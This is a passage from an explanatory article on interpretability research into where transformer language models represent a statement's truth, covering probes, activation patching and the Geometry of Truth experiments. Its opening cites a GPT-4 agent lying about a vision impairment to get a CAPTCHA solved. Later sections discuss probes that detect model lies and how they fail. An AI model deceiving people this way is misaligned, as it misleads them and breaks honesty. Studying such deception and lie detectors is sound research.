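# Where Transformer Language Models Represent the Truth of a Statement

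## What it means to look for truth inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which turn each piece of the text into a list of numbers and revise those numbers over many steps. Anyone who can run a model on their own hardware can record these intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers use the recordings to study whether activations differ systematically between true and false statements and, if so, at which step and over which words. This line of research expanded rapidly around 2023.

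Researchers look for truth inside language models partly for practical reasons. Models output falsehoods, sometimes because they lack the right information and sometimes despite having it. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites a case documented by OpenAI in which an agent built on GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have a vision impairment. The agent's written reasoning revealed the lie. When a model's text contains no such evidence, its activations are one of the few other places to look.

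### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

One sentence Marks and Tegmark used in their experiments is "The city of Chicago is in Canada." A model first splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. With one token for each word and one for the full stop, the sentence has eight tokens, though real models sometimes split a word in two or add a marker at the start. Each token's place in the sequence is its token position. The model begins with a fixed vector for each token, called its embedding, so at this stage the vector for "Canada" is the same whether or not the sentence mentions Chicago.

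The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, which researchers number from the input upward. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised a useful way to picture this. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it:

new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

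The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one token position at a time. Layers add to the stream rather than replace it, so whatever layer 12 writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Information found in a vector recorded after layer 20 may therefore come from an earlier layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

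Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. A layer has many of them, and they run in parallel. Each head does three things:

1. It computes a "value" vector from the residual stream at each token position.
2. For the position it is updating, it takes a weighted average of those value vectors. The weights depend on how well the tokens match by a criterion that the head acquired in training.
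3. It transforms the average and adds the result to the residual stream at that position.

In the models discussed here, the attention weights on later tokens are always zero, so information flows only from left to right. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) states that a head updating position *i* can draw on position *j* only if *j* ≤ *i*.

This limits where the model can represent a statement's truth. "The city of Chicago is in Canada." and "The city of Chicago is in Illinois." share their first six tokens, so the activations over those tokens are identical at every layer, and no method could use them to tell the true sentence from the false one. The difference in truth can first appear over "Canada" or "Illinois", once an attention head has brought in information about Chicago. It can also appear over the full stop, which has almost no content of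 its own but comes after the rest of the sentence.

### How many places there are to look

The activations form a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Each cell holds a vector. LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, has 40 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers, according to *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?* (2023). With eight tokens, one short sentence has 320 cells, or about 1.6 million numbers. Only the 80 cells for "Canada" and the full stop come late enough in the sentence to combine the city with the country. A 100-token reply has 4,000 cells, and in principle any of them could matter.

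Researchers can also look at individual attention heads before their outputs merge into the residual stream. The original LLaMA-13B has 40 layers with 40 heads each (*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, 2026), which gives 1,600 separate head outputs at every token position.

Models have different numbers of layers, which makes raw layer numbers hard to compare. The 7B, 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2 have 32, 40 and 80 layers, so layer 15 is near the middle of the smallest model but less than a fifth of the way up the largest. Dividing the layer number by the total number of layers gives the depth, which for layer 15 is 0.47, 0.38 and 0.19 in the three models.

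### Reading a cell with a linear probe

The simplest way to find out whether a cell contains information about truth is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on it. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method for image models in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many locations, which take measurements without affecting what they measure. In one network, the error rate on test images fell from 94% for probes on an early layer to 31% for probes on the last layer.

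A layer can't add information about an image that was not already in its input, so that drop doesn't mean later layers contain more information about the image. Alain and Bengio explain that a linear probe measures how conveniently the information is laid out, not how much of it there is. Similarly, the eight embeddings of the Chicago sentence already determine what it states, but no simple rule applied to them yields "false". If a simple rule works at layer 15, the layers below have changed how the information is laid out so that the rule can use it.

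For truth, the procedure starts with a set of statements that people have labelled true or false. The researcher runs each one through the model and saves the vector *h* from one cell, for example layer 15 over the full stop. (The layer and tokens from which a probe takes its activations are its read position.) Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the standard logistic form:

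p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

μ is the average vector over the training statements, and w is a vector of the same length as h. Training adjusts w until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A dot product of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, 0 gives 0.5 and −2 gives 0.12. The vector w is a candidate truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate.

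A probe's accuracy on its training statements proves very little. Poulis and colleagues work mainly with a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries, and their basic set of city statements has 1,116 training examples. When vectors have more entries than there are training examples, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, even random ones. The useful measure is accuracy on statements the probe has not seen (478 here), preferably statements about other topics or with another grammatical form.

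There is an even simpler way to get a direction. Average the vectors of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

This is the difference in means. It involves no fitting, and the score of a new statement is again a dot product, θ · h. Marks and Tegmark show that it can find the truth direction when logistic regression doesn't. Suppose activations had only two entries and a model stored truth along (1, 0). Suppose it also stored something irrelevant, such as the size of the city, along (1, 1), and that size varied a lot but equally among true and false statements. City size then cancels out of the subtraction, and the difference in means points along (1, 0). Logistic regression tends towards (1, −1), because that direction ignores city size and so separates the two groups more cleanly. It classifies this data better, but it isn't the direction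 in which the model stores truth. Marks and Tegmark also give a corrected version for classifying new data of the same kind as the training data. It multiplies θ by the inverse of the covariance matrix (a table of how the entries vary together within each group). This tilts the decision boundary as logistic regression does, while θ itself remains the estimate of the truth direction.

### Changing a cell by activation patching

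A successful probe shows that someone can read truth off a cell, but not whether the model uses it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, you might recover the word from the ripples, but that is no evidence that the pond represents the word.

To find out whether the output depends on a cell, researchers change the cell and watch the output. The usual method is activation patching, for which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, wrote a practical guide. Applied to the example, it needs a true sentence that matches the false one token for token, such as "The city of Toronto is in Canada." It also needs a prompt that makes the model judge the sentence, so the text continues with "This statement is:" and opens with two solved examples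 that end in TRUE and FALSE. Then:

1. Run the model on the Toronto version and save the vector in every cell.
2. Run it on the Chicago version, but at one chosen cell put in the saved Toronto vector. Everything downstream now works from the replacement.
3. Record how far the output has moved from FALSE towards TRUE.
4. Repeat for the next cell, until the whole grid is done.

If the output changes a lot, the cell carries something that the verdict depends on, while a small change means that swapping that cell alone has little effect on the verdict. When Marks and Tegmark ran this test on LLaMA-2-13B, three groups of cells stood out.

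What a patching experiment can detect depends on the pair of sentences used. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates the parts that represent the language. The Chicago and Toronto sentences differ in both city and truth value, so a large effect over the city name may reflect only the change of city.

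The direction of the copy also matters. Copying a cell from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether the cell is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way, called noising, tests whether the cell is necessary to maintain it. A cell can pass one test and fail the other, for instance when a second cell holds the same information.

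### Scoring a probe with AUROC

Most studies of probes report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Google's teaching page *Classification* defines it as the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

Say a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a true statement with a false one. The true statement scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. A value well below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 separates the two groups well but has the wrong sign, and flipping its predictions would raise the AUROC to 0.9.

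AUROC does not depend on the cutoff between "true" and "false". If we subtract 0.5 from all six scores, AUROC is still 0.89, but a probe with a cutoff at 0.5 now classifies every statement as false. This is a serious limitation for someone who wants to raise an alarm when a model lies, because the alarm needs a cutoff.

### Three different labels

A probe can only learn the labels it gets, and studies that all talk about "truth" attach their labels to three different things.

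One possible label is whether a statement in the input is true. "The city of Chicago is in Canada." is false no matter who wrote it or what the model goes on to output. Marks and Tegmark study only this label. They don't count a question followed by its answer ("What country is Paris in? France") as a statement with a truth value. They also exclude insincere opinions, and falsehoods that a model produces because the user asked for a wrong answer.

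Truth can also mean that the model's own answer is correct. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) ask a model a question, such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?", let it reply at any length, and compare the reply with the known answer, "Hartford". They label a match 1 and an error 0, and discard refusals. These labels are specific to the model, since another model may get the same question wrong.

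The last is whether the model is lying, meaning that it asserts something it represents as false. It is difficult to establish what the model represents as false without already having a working probe. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) follows an existing benchmark in using behaviour instead, and takes a model's belief to be whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. This separates lies from honest mistakes. A model that always places Chicago in Canada is wrong but not lying, while one that normally answers "the United States" but switches to "Canada" when instructed to deceive is both wrong and lying. A model with a mistaken belief could even lie by giving the correct answer.

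Sometimes you can't tell from the text alone whether a reply is honest. One of Al Zami and colleagues' test sets contains 190 replies from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that all read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 are lies, because the model had shown elsewhere that it could answer the question, and 112 are honest.

We have no reason to expect the same cell to be best for all three labels. For a statement in the input, the evidence is complete once the model has processed the last word, and Marks and Tegmark take their LLaMA-2-13B activations from layer 15 at the full stop. For the model's own answer, a cell before the reply begins may reflect how likely the model is to get the question right. But if two sampled replies to the same prompt differ, the prompt's activations are the same for both and can't be used to determine which is correct. Orgad and colleagues get their strongest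 signal from the tokens that spell out the answer itself. For lies, Al Zami and colleagues average over all the tokens of the reply, and their results vary with the layer. The best layer is not settled even for input statements. Poulis and colleagues found none that was best for both simple facts and arithmetic.

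## Swapping activations between a true and a false statement in LLaMA-2

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023; revised 2024) reports one of the first cell-by-cell searches of a model's activations for those that affect its judgement of a statement. Its models are several generations old, but the experiment shows well what swapping activations can establish, and where the inference from "this cell changes the answer" to "this cell represents truth" becomes unreliable.

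### The prompt and the swap

The prompt contains two labeled examples, one placing Tokyo in Japan (TRUE) and one placing Hanoi in Poland (FALSE). The statement that Chicago is in Canada comes next, followed by "This statement is:" for the model to complete. Replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" changes the correct answer from FALSE to TRUE.

The two prompts are identical up to the city name, which leaves nine token positions to test, from the city name to the final colon. With 40 layers, that makes 360 cells. For each one, Marks and Tegmark put the vector from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and recorded

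log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE)

for the next token. To take invented numbers, a model that gives TRUE a probability of 20% and FALSE 60% scores −1.1, and one that gives them the opposite probabilities scores +1.1. A model computes its probabilities by exponentiating a raw score for each token, called a logit, and dividing by a total that is the same for all tokens. The total cancels out of the formula above, which is therefore simply the difference between two logits. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this measure, partly because it can also detect components that push against the correct answer. The same paper recommends replacing a token with a comparable one over adding random noise, since the altered prompt is then still ordinary text. The Chicago and Toronto prompts meet both recommendations.

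### Three groups of influential cells

In LLaMA-2-13B, the swaps with a large effect fall in three places:

- over the city name, in the early layers
- over "Canada" and the full stop, in roughly layers 8 to 14
- over the final colon of the prompt, in the later layers

The first and last of these were inevitable. Copying the Toronto vector over the city name before the first layer amounts to editing the prompt, so it changes the answer completely. Copying it at later layers still has an effect until later positions have received the relevant information from the city name. The next token depends only on the vector over the final colon after the last layer, so swapping that vector produces the Toronto answer however the model computed it. Marks and Tegmark also applied the model's output step directly to the influential cells over the colon. The top tokens were "true", "True" and "TRUE", so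 the answer is already decodable there.

The cells over "Canada" and the full stop are more informative. Attention heads at the colon could draw on "Toronto" and "Canada" directly, so the architecture doesn't force information about the city to pass through the full stop. Marks and Tegmark suspect that these cells hold the statement's truth value because they lie at the end of the statement, where the model can first combine the city and the country, and because changing them changes whether the model outputs TRUE or FALSE. At about the same time, other researchers saw information gather over punctuation in a different task. An earlier version of the paper reported the same arrangement in the original LLaMA-13B, using one statement that the Spanish word "uno" means "floor" and another that it means "one". The middle group in that model covered layers 7 to 13.

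This makes truth a reasonable hypothesis, which is how Marks and Tegmark present it. But swapping the vector at the full stop transfers everything that differs between the two runs at that point. Besides being true, the Toronto sentence is about Toronto, pairs a city with its country, and is probably more likely to occur in ordinary text. The result also holds only for prompts of this kind, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn.

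They also point out that a patched vector reflects all the computation before it. The Toronto vector from layer 14 comes from earlier layers that were all processing Toronto. A large effect at layer 14 therefore doesn't show that the model compared the city with the country in that layer or over that token. The model could have made the comparison over "Canada" a few layers earlier and then passed the result to the full stop.

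### Why they probed the full stop

To train probes, Marks and Tegmark needed a single cell. They took the last layer of the middle group, on the reasoning that the representation of truth should be most developed there. In LLaMA-2-13B, this is layer 15 over the full stop. (An earlier version of the paper gives layer 14, which may only reflect whether the count starts at 0 or 1.)

The patching results also made the last word a candidate for where the model represents truth. However, principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, showed that activations over the last word varied mainly according to which word it was. The vector over "Canada" starts out as the embedding of "Canada", and much of that embedding remains in the residual stream. A full stop has the same embedding in every statement, so any difference between statements at that position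 has to come from earlier tokens.

That makes truth easier to see over the full stop, but it doesn't mean that truth is missing from the last word. A probe trained on true/false labels can find truth even when it isn't the largest source of variation. Marks and Tegmark also built the city statements so that the country alone doesn't indicate whether a statement is true. They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each appears in the true statements, so "China" is as common in the false statements as in the true ones. Variation between countries should therefore largely cancel out in a difference in means.

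*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises relying on the full stop more generally. For "Boston is in the US.", it recommends probing at the last word, "US", where the claim becomes complete, instead of counting on the model to carry the signal to the end of the sentence. The swaps in LLaMA-2-13B also had a strong effect over the last word, so they are not evidence that the full stop holds the whole signal.

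### Adding a direction to the activations

A second experiment removes some of the ambiguity in the swap. Marks and Tegmark added a single direction θ, derived from a large set of statements, instead of swapping in a whole vector from another sentence. If the full stop merely passed on the word "Toronto", a direction averaged over hundreds of cities would not be expected to work, especially on statements about other subjects.

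They derived θ from 1,496 statements about cities and the same number of negated ones, which say that a city is *not* in some country. They then tested it on 354 statements about Spanish words, half of them with wrong translations, such as "silla" meaning "neighbor" (it means "chair"). They put each statement on the last line of a prompt that began with solved examples. While the model processed the prompt, they added θ for false statements and subtracted it for true ones, at the two positions at the end of the statement, in every layer of the middle group.

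θ is scaled so that adding it once moves the average false statement to the average true one, as measured by the probe's score. A difference in means already has the right length because it is the gap between the two averages. But θ is added in each of about seven layers, and these additions accumulate in the residual stream, so the total shift can be several times the natural gap between true and false statements. The experiment therefore shows that a large shift along θ changes the model's answer, which is weaker evidence than the same result from a shift of natural size.

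To measure the effect, they used the normalized indirect effect (NIE). Let PD be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over a set of statements. For false statements that the intervention pushes towards TRUE,

NIE = (PD of false statements with θ added − PD of false statements) / (PD of true statements − PD of false statements)

where the terms that don't mention θ come from runs without any intervention. An NIE of 0 means that adding θ did nothing. At 1, the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels statements that really are true. Values above 1 are possible, if the push overshoots. For true statements pushed towards FALSE, the formula is the same with the roles of true and false exchanged.

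Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average PD is −0.5 for false statements and 0.7 for true ones, and that adding θ raises the average for false statements to 0.4. This increase of 0.9 is three quarters of the original gap of 1.2, so the NIE is 0.75. The NIE doesn't measure what fraction of statements changed label. With the same starting points, an NIE of 0.33 would raise the average PD for false statements only to about −0.1, which still favors FALSE.

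Marks and Tegmark report these values for LLaMA-2-13B:

| How they obtained θ | False statements pushed towards TRUE | True statements pushed towards FALSE |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, city statements and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Logistic regression, same statements | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The difference in means computed from city statements nearly closes the gap between true and false statements about Spanish vocabulary, in both directions, so the end of the statement must carry more than the identity of a city. The effect is even stronger in the original LLaMA-13B, where the most effective intervention moves the average prediction for true statements from TRUE with 77% probability to FALSE with 92% probability, an NIE of 1.41.

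Logistic regression does much worse with the same training statements. This is consistent with the city-size example, where the direction it finds tends to tilt away from the one in which the model stores truth. A direction that classifies statements well can still work poorly for changing the model's answer.

### How far the result carries over

In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated the intervention on LLaMA-2-13B with their own software. When they added the difference in means in layers 8 to 14, they got 0.88 and 0.98, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 in the original. Their probe accuracies matched the original less closely, differing by up to 10.5 percentage points across 24 comparisons.

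Results on other models are mixed. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that pushing activations along a difference in means switched the True or False label in almost all cases in LLaMA, Mistral and SmolLM models. Qwen was the exception on most datasets, and Qwen and Mistral generally needed a stronger push. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separated directions that track truth in one subject area from a direction that tracks it across areas. It tested them on correct and incorrect answers to questions, so it isn't a direct repetition. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, most of the area-specific directions shifted the model's preference between answers the expected way, with a mean effect of +0.05. The general direction shifted it the wrong way, by 0.07 on average. If that holds up, the model may not use the general direction when it answers.

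The location of the middle group also varies within LLaMA-2. Marks and Tegmark ran the patching experiment on the 7B, 13B and 70B models. They found the full-stop pattern in all three for statements about cities, but only in the 7B and 13B models for Spanish translations.

The patching result doesn't establish that the 70B model keeps the truth of a translation somewhere other than the full stop. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that if an output requires two components to be right at once, restoring only one has no effect, so a search that swaps one cell at a time misses both. The 70B model might spread the relevant information over the last word and the full stop, or the final colon might get it directly from the last word. In either case, a researcher who relies on the full stop in a model bigger than the 13B, or on a topic other than cities, is making an assumption that already failed once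 in the original paper.

### Truth or likely text

The last row of the table above is the hardest result to reconcile with the truth interpretation. As a control, Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 pieces of text unrelated to the true and false statements. Each was up to 100 tokens long and ended with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely one. The difference between the two groups' mean activations gives a direction for likely text. Shifting activations along this direction covered 70% of the gap for false statements and 54% for true ones.

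In an earlier version of the paper, which reported similar numbers, Marks and Tegmark described the effect of the likely-text directions as much smaller than that of the truth directions. This is accurate for logistic regression, where the likely-text direction had an NIE of only 0.05 and 0.06 in LLaMA-2-13B. But it understates the effect for the difference in means, where a direction derived without truth labels had about four fifths of the truth direction's effect on false statements and more than half on true ones. Moving the answer from FALSE to TRUE is therefore not enough to show that a direction represents truth.

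Statements whose truth doesn't match their likelihood provide better evidence on this point. For example, LLaMA-13B's top continuation of "China is not a country in" is "Asia", which makes the sentence false. In a comment on the LessWrong post *how well do truth probes generalise*, Marks reports that the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it is −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations. The false statements in these sets therefore tend to be more likely than the true ones. Truth probes still often work on these sets, while probes for likely text generally do badly.

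More recently, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in a different way in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. Using Llama 3.3 70B, they trained a probe on Marks and Tegmark's city and translation statements and their negations. They then wrote prompts whose worked examples reward wrong answers, which made a false answer more likely than the true one. The probe still ranked true answers above false ones, with an AUROC of 0.982, so it doesn't track likelihood. But something other than truth can still determine its ranking. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong one followed it. For example, when the instruction asked for square brackets, the correct answer to 7 + 6 was written "(13)" and the wrong one "[11]". The probe almost always ranked the wrong answers above the correct ones in this test, with an AUROC of 0.070.

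### Truth or association

The other rival explanation is that the model represents whether two things belong together, as Toronto and Canada do but Chicago and Canada don't. In plain statements like these, the two things belong together exactly when the statement is true, so swapping activations between the statements can't show whether the model represents truth or this association. The data explorer that Marks and Tegmark published with the paper lists the relation "is in the country of" as a possible feature of this kind.

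Negation separates the two. "The city of Chicago is not in Canada." is true although the pairing is wrong. This is also why it matters that θ came from both kinds of statement. Suppose the vector over the full stop has the form

h = t · τ + a · α

where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, a is +1 if the city and country belong together and −1 if they don't, and τ and α are the directions for truth and association. In plain statements a = t, and the difference in means is 2τ + 2α. In negated ones a = −t, which gives 2τ − 2α. Pooling equal numbers of both leaves 2τ, and the association has cancelled out.

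The effect of θ grew somewhat despite this cancellation, which should have destroyed it if the answer depended on association alone. In the earlier version's figures for LLaMA-2-13B, adding negated statements to the training set raised the NIE from 0.77 to 0.85 for false statements and from 0.81 to 0.95 for true ones. This is the paper's best argument that the intervention acts on more than association, though it relies on the assumption that the model represents association equally strongly in plain and negated sentences. In fact, the alignment between the directions for plain and negated statements changes from layer to layer.

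The cancellation also removes only features that reverse when "not" is added to a statement. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements don't separate being true from being commonly believed or verifiable. In the LessWrong comments, Marks suggests that models of intermediate size may represent something like "accurate factual recall", and says probes on LLaMA-2-13B seemed to transfer better among sets of recalled facts, such as cities and Spanish words, than to comparisons of numbers. The intervention applied a direction learned from cities to Spanish words, so a direction for accurate recall would have worked too.

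Later evidence shows that the worry about association is justified for at least some models. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used probes at the last token of the prompt to examine models before and after the further training that turns them into assistants. The measure, d′, is the distance between the average scores of true and false statements in units of their spread, and it is negative when the order is reversed. In two models without the further training, a direction derived from plain statements reflected the association between city and country regardless of negation, with d′ values of −1.28 and −1.43. After the training, the values were +0.69 and +3.05. Yet probes could decode the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in every model Laubrock tested, including those two before the further training.

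## What punctuation and final tokens carry

In the city statements that Marks and Tegmark used, the full stop is both a punctuation mark and the last token. Either fact could explain why it had such a strong effect in LLaMA-2. Perhaps models generally use punctuation to store the meaning of a clause, or perhaps the test sentences are so short that few other tokens could hold the information. Experiments with longer texts and other tasks help distinguish these explanations, although most don't measure truth.

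### Why a late token can hold a whole clause

An attention head can draw on every earlier position, so a later token's activations can reflect more of the text. *Monkey Jump* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning methods, tested this by training linear classifiers to predict task labels from single tokens. At layer 23, the classifiers were 47–57% accurate on the 30th token from the end and 82–90% accurate on the final token. A late token can therefore hold a summary of the text before it, but it doesn't necessarily do so.

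Punctuation may hold a cleaner summary of the preceding text than a content word does because it has so little content of its own. To test how much of the preceding text a single token retains, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, combined the token's activations from all layers into one vector and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the text from it. On fragments of Wikipedia, punctuation marks and determiners (words like "the") gave the best reconstructions, and nouns were among the worst. This held for every OPT, Phi and Llama model they examined. Since "the" doesn't end a clause, its position can't explain why it retains so much context, though its lack of content might.

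Recovering the text from a token doesn't show that the model uses that token, so Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted such tokens from the input. Without punctuation, four models lost 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They lost 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong-4k, where the relevant facts are scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of distracting text. The larger loss on long texts is consistent with punctuation storing context. However, deleting punctuation also makes the text harder to parse and less like the models' training text, which could lower accuracy even if punctuation stored nothing. Editing activations without changing the text is a better test.

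### Sentiment at commas and full stops

The best-known test of this kind is about sentiment. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. An invitation to a gala arrives, and the story stops at "John feels very". The model should continue with "excited" if John loves parties and "nervous" if he hates them.

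They then swapped in activations from a story with the opposite preferences and measured how much the logit difference between the two answers fell. They kept the attention weights fixed during the swap so that the heads could not attend less to the altered tokens. Swapping the preference phrases together with their commas reduced the difference by 75%, swapping only the words before the commas reduced it by 38%, and swapping only the commas reduced it by 37%. The commas thus mattered about as much as the phrases before them, a pattern Tigges and colleagues call the "summarization motif".

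The effect of punctuation also grew with distance. In a version where each preference ended in a full stop, Tigges and colleagues added irrelevant sentences after the preference, for example about someone's red hat. With no extra text, swapping the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrases. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. In Marks and Tegmark's prompt, only a few words separate the statement's full stop from the model's answer. If truth behaves like sentiment in this respect, short test sentences would make the full stop look less important than it is in longer texts. That assumption is very uncertain, and the trend comes from one kind of story.

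Tigges and colleagues also tested Pythia-2.8B on real film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then removed the sentiment direction from the activations by setting each vector's component along that direction to a neutral value. Removing it at every token and layer lowered accuracy to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Hollinsworth, Tigges and Geiger, 2024), the later published version of this work, describes the drop at commas as close to half of the full effect. Measured by logit difference, the share seems smaller, since removing the direction everywhere reduced the difference by 71% and removing it only at commas reduced it by 18%.

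Replacing the whole vector over each comma with the average comma vector lowered accuracy by 19 points, while removing only the sentiment direction lowered it by 18. So for this task, nearly all the useful information at the commas seems to lie along that direction.

Summaries also appeared at tokens other than punctuation. Tigges and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts that describe a film and end with "Conclusion: This movie is", and the summary appeared at the last "movie". In the party stories, some attention heads also wrote to the second mention of the person's name. Like commas, these tokens come after the relevant words and before the answer.

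### Erasing and swapping punctuation

*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) studies a task closer to judging truth. Each prompt gives facts and rules and then asks a question, as in "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The model must answer True, False or Unknown. Three small models reached 93–96% accuracy after fine-tuning on the task.

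Chauhan and colleagues used two tests to measure how much the models depend on punctuation at a given layer. To test necessity, they set the activations over the full stops and question mark to zero and left all other tokens alone. If accuracy collapses, the model depends on those tokens at that layer. To test sufficiency, they kept only the punctuation activations and set the rest to zero. In a separate interchange test, they replaced the activation over the first full stop with one from another prompt. For example, when the original prompt began "Dave is nice." and the other began "Ben is purple.", they asked "Is Ben purple?" and counted how often the model gave the answer the other prompt would require.

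| Model | Layers where punctuation is sufficient | Layers where it is both necessary and sufficient | Effect of swapping the first full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | 7 to 11 | 5 of 12 | Peaks at layer 4 |
| DeepSeek, 1.3 billion | First and last | 1 of 24 | Jumps from about 20% to 60% at layer 4, then falls back |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 12, 15 and 17 | None | Negligible |

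The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence for storage at punctuation than it looks, because most of it comes from the question mark. By itself, the question mark is both necessary and sufficient in layer 4 and in the last five layers. It is also the last token of the example prompts. If GPT-2 produces its answer from that position, the late layers there will matter whether or not the model stores information at punctuation, as they did at the final colon in LLaMA-2.

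The full stops are more informative. Erasing them in any of layers 0 to 4 ruins GPT-2's accuracy, although they aren't sufficient on their own in those layers. At layer 4, however, GPT-2 does well when the question mark is the only token left and badly when only the full stops are missing, so it does worse with more of the prompt available. Chauhan and colleagues kept the full stops at zero and restored a growing share of the other tokens, from one in 15 to four in five, and accuracy fell as the share grew. They suggest that the other tokens dilute the question mark. A mixture of ordinary vectors and zeros, which a model never encounters in normal use, may instead disrupt attention in ways that have little to do with what the full stops store. The paper also doesn't test erasing other kinds of token, so its results don't establish that punctuation is special.

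The interchange test swaps activations instead of setting them to zero, and its results better fit the idea that the full stop stores information. When Chauhan and colleagues swapped the first sentence without its full stop, the effect was large in early layers and then dropped sharply. In both GPT-2 and DeepSeek, the drop coincided with the peak at the full stop in layer 4, as we would expect if information moved from the words to the full stop at about that point. Layer 4 is at a relative depth of 0.33 in GPT-2 and 0.17 in DeepSeek. Marks and Tegmark found the full-stop effect in LLaMA-2-13B between 0.20 and 0.35, so the GPT-2 figure is within their range and the DeepSeek figure is just below it.

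Results for content words inside rules were less clear. For rules of the form "if A, then B", swapping B changed GPT-2's answer as expected in about 50% of cases at the first layer but only about 5% by layer 6. For rules of the form "all A are B", the rate stayed around 40% or higher in every layer of all three models. Chauhan and colleagues conclude that the models keep processing B throughout. But a rate that is still 40% after the last layer may just count cases where the answer would have matched anyway, because a swap there can't affect the answer unless it is at the final token.

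They also ran a layer-swap test, which replaces one layer's activations for the whole prompt with another layer's. The middle layers of GPT-2 and Gemma were hard to replace, while DeepSeek's layers became more interchangeable on prompts with rules. This is another difference between the models, but the test doesn't directly measure the role of punctuation.

Nobody knows why Gemma behaves so differently. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the cause is the length of text each model can handle, which they say is shortest for GPT-2 and longest for Gemma. But their own overview of the models lists the longest limit for DeepSeek, at about 16,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 for Gemma and 1,000 for GPT-2. They also suggest that Gemma differs because it learned partly by imitating a larger model. The models also differ in size, architecture and fine-tuning method, so comparing only three of them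 can't identify the cause.

Models also store information at punctuation in longer texts and other tasks, so the effect isn't limited to short sentences about cities. But it isn't universal, so a researcher who wants to rely on it in a new model has to test for it first.

### A probe that looks at every token

Germans Savcisens and Tina Eliassi-Rad object to this reliance in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They doubt that the signal always survives to the last token, and they point out that in ordinary text it is often unclear where a claim ends.

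A probe trained on the last tokens of statements can give misleading results when applied to other tokens. One difference-in-means probe, trained on the last tokens of city statements in Llama-3-8B, gave confident labels to words such as "the", "city" and "of", where the text had not yet asserted anything. In one example that continued past the statement, the probe correctly gave the label "false" at the full stop, then switched to "true", with a score of 0.95, at a final question mark.

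The probe's meaningless scores on phrases like "the city of" are a serious problem for anyone who wants to scan a document for falsehoods, but they are weaker evidence about where truth is represented. The probe was trained only on last tokens, and a linear classifier produces a score for any vector it receives, so these scores don't rule out a good signal at the full stop.

Their alternative, called sAwMIL, treats a statement as a bag of tokens. The label belongs to the bag, and the method has to work out which tokens justify it. It learns three separate probes, for true statements, false statements and statements that are neither. The last group pairs invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." For the "true" probe, training works like this:

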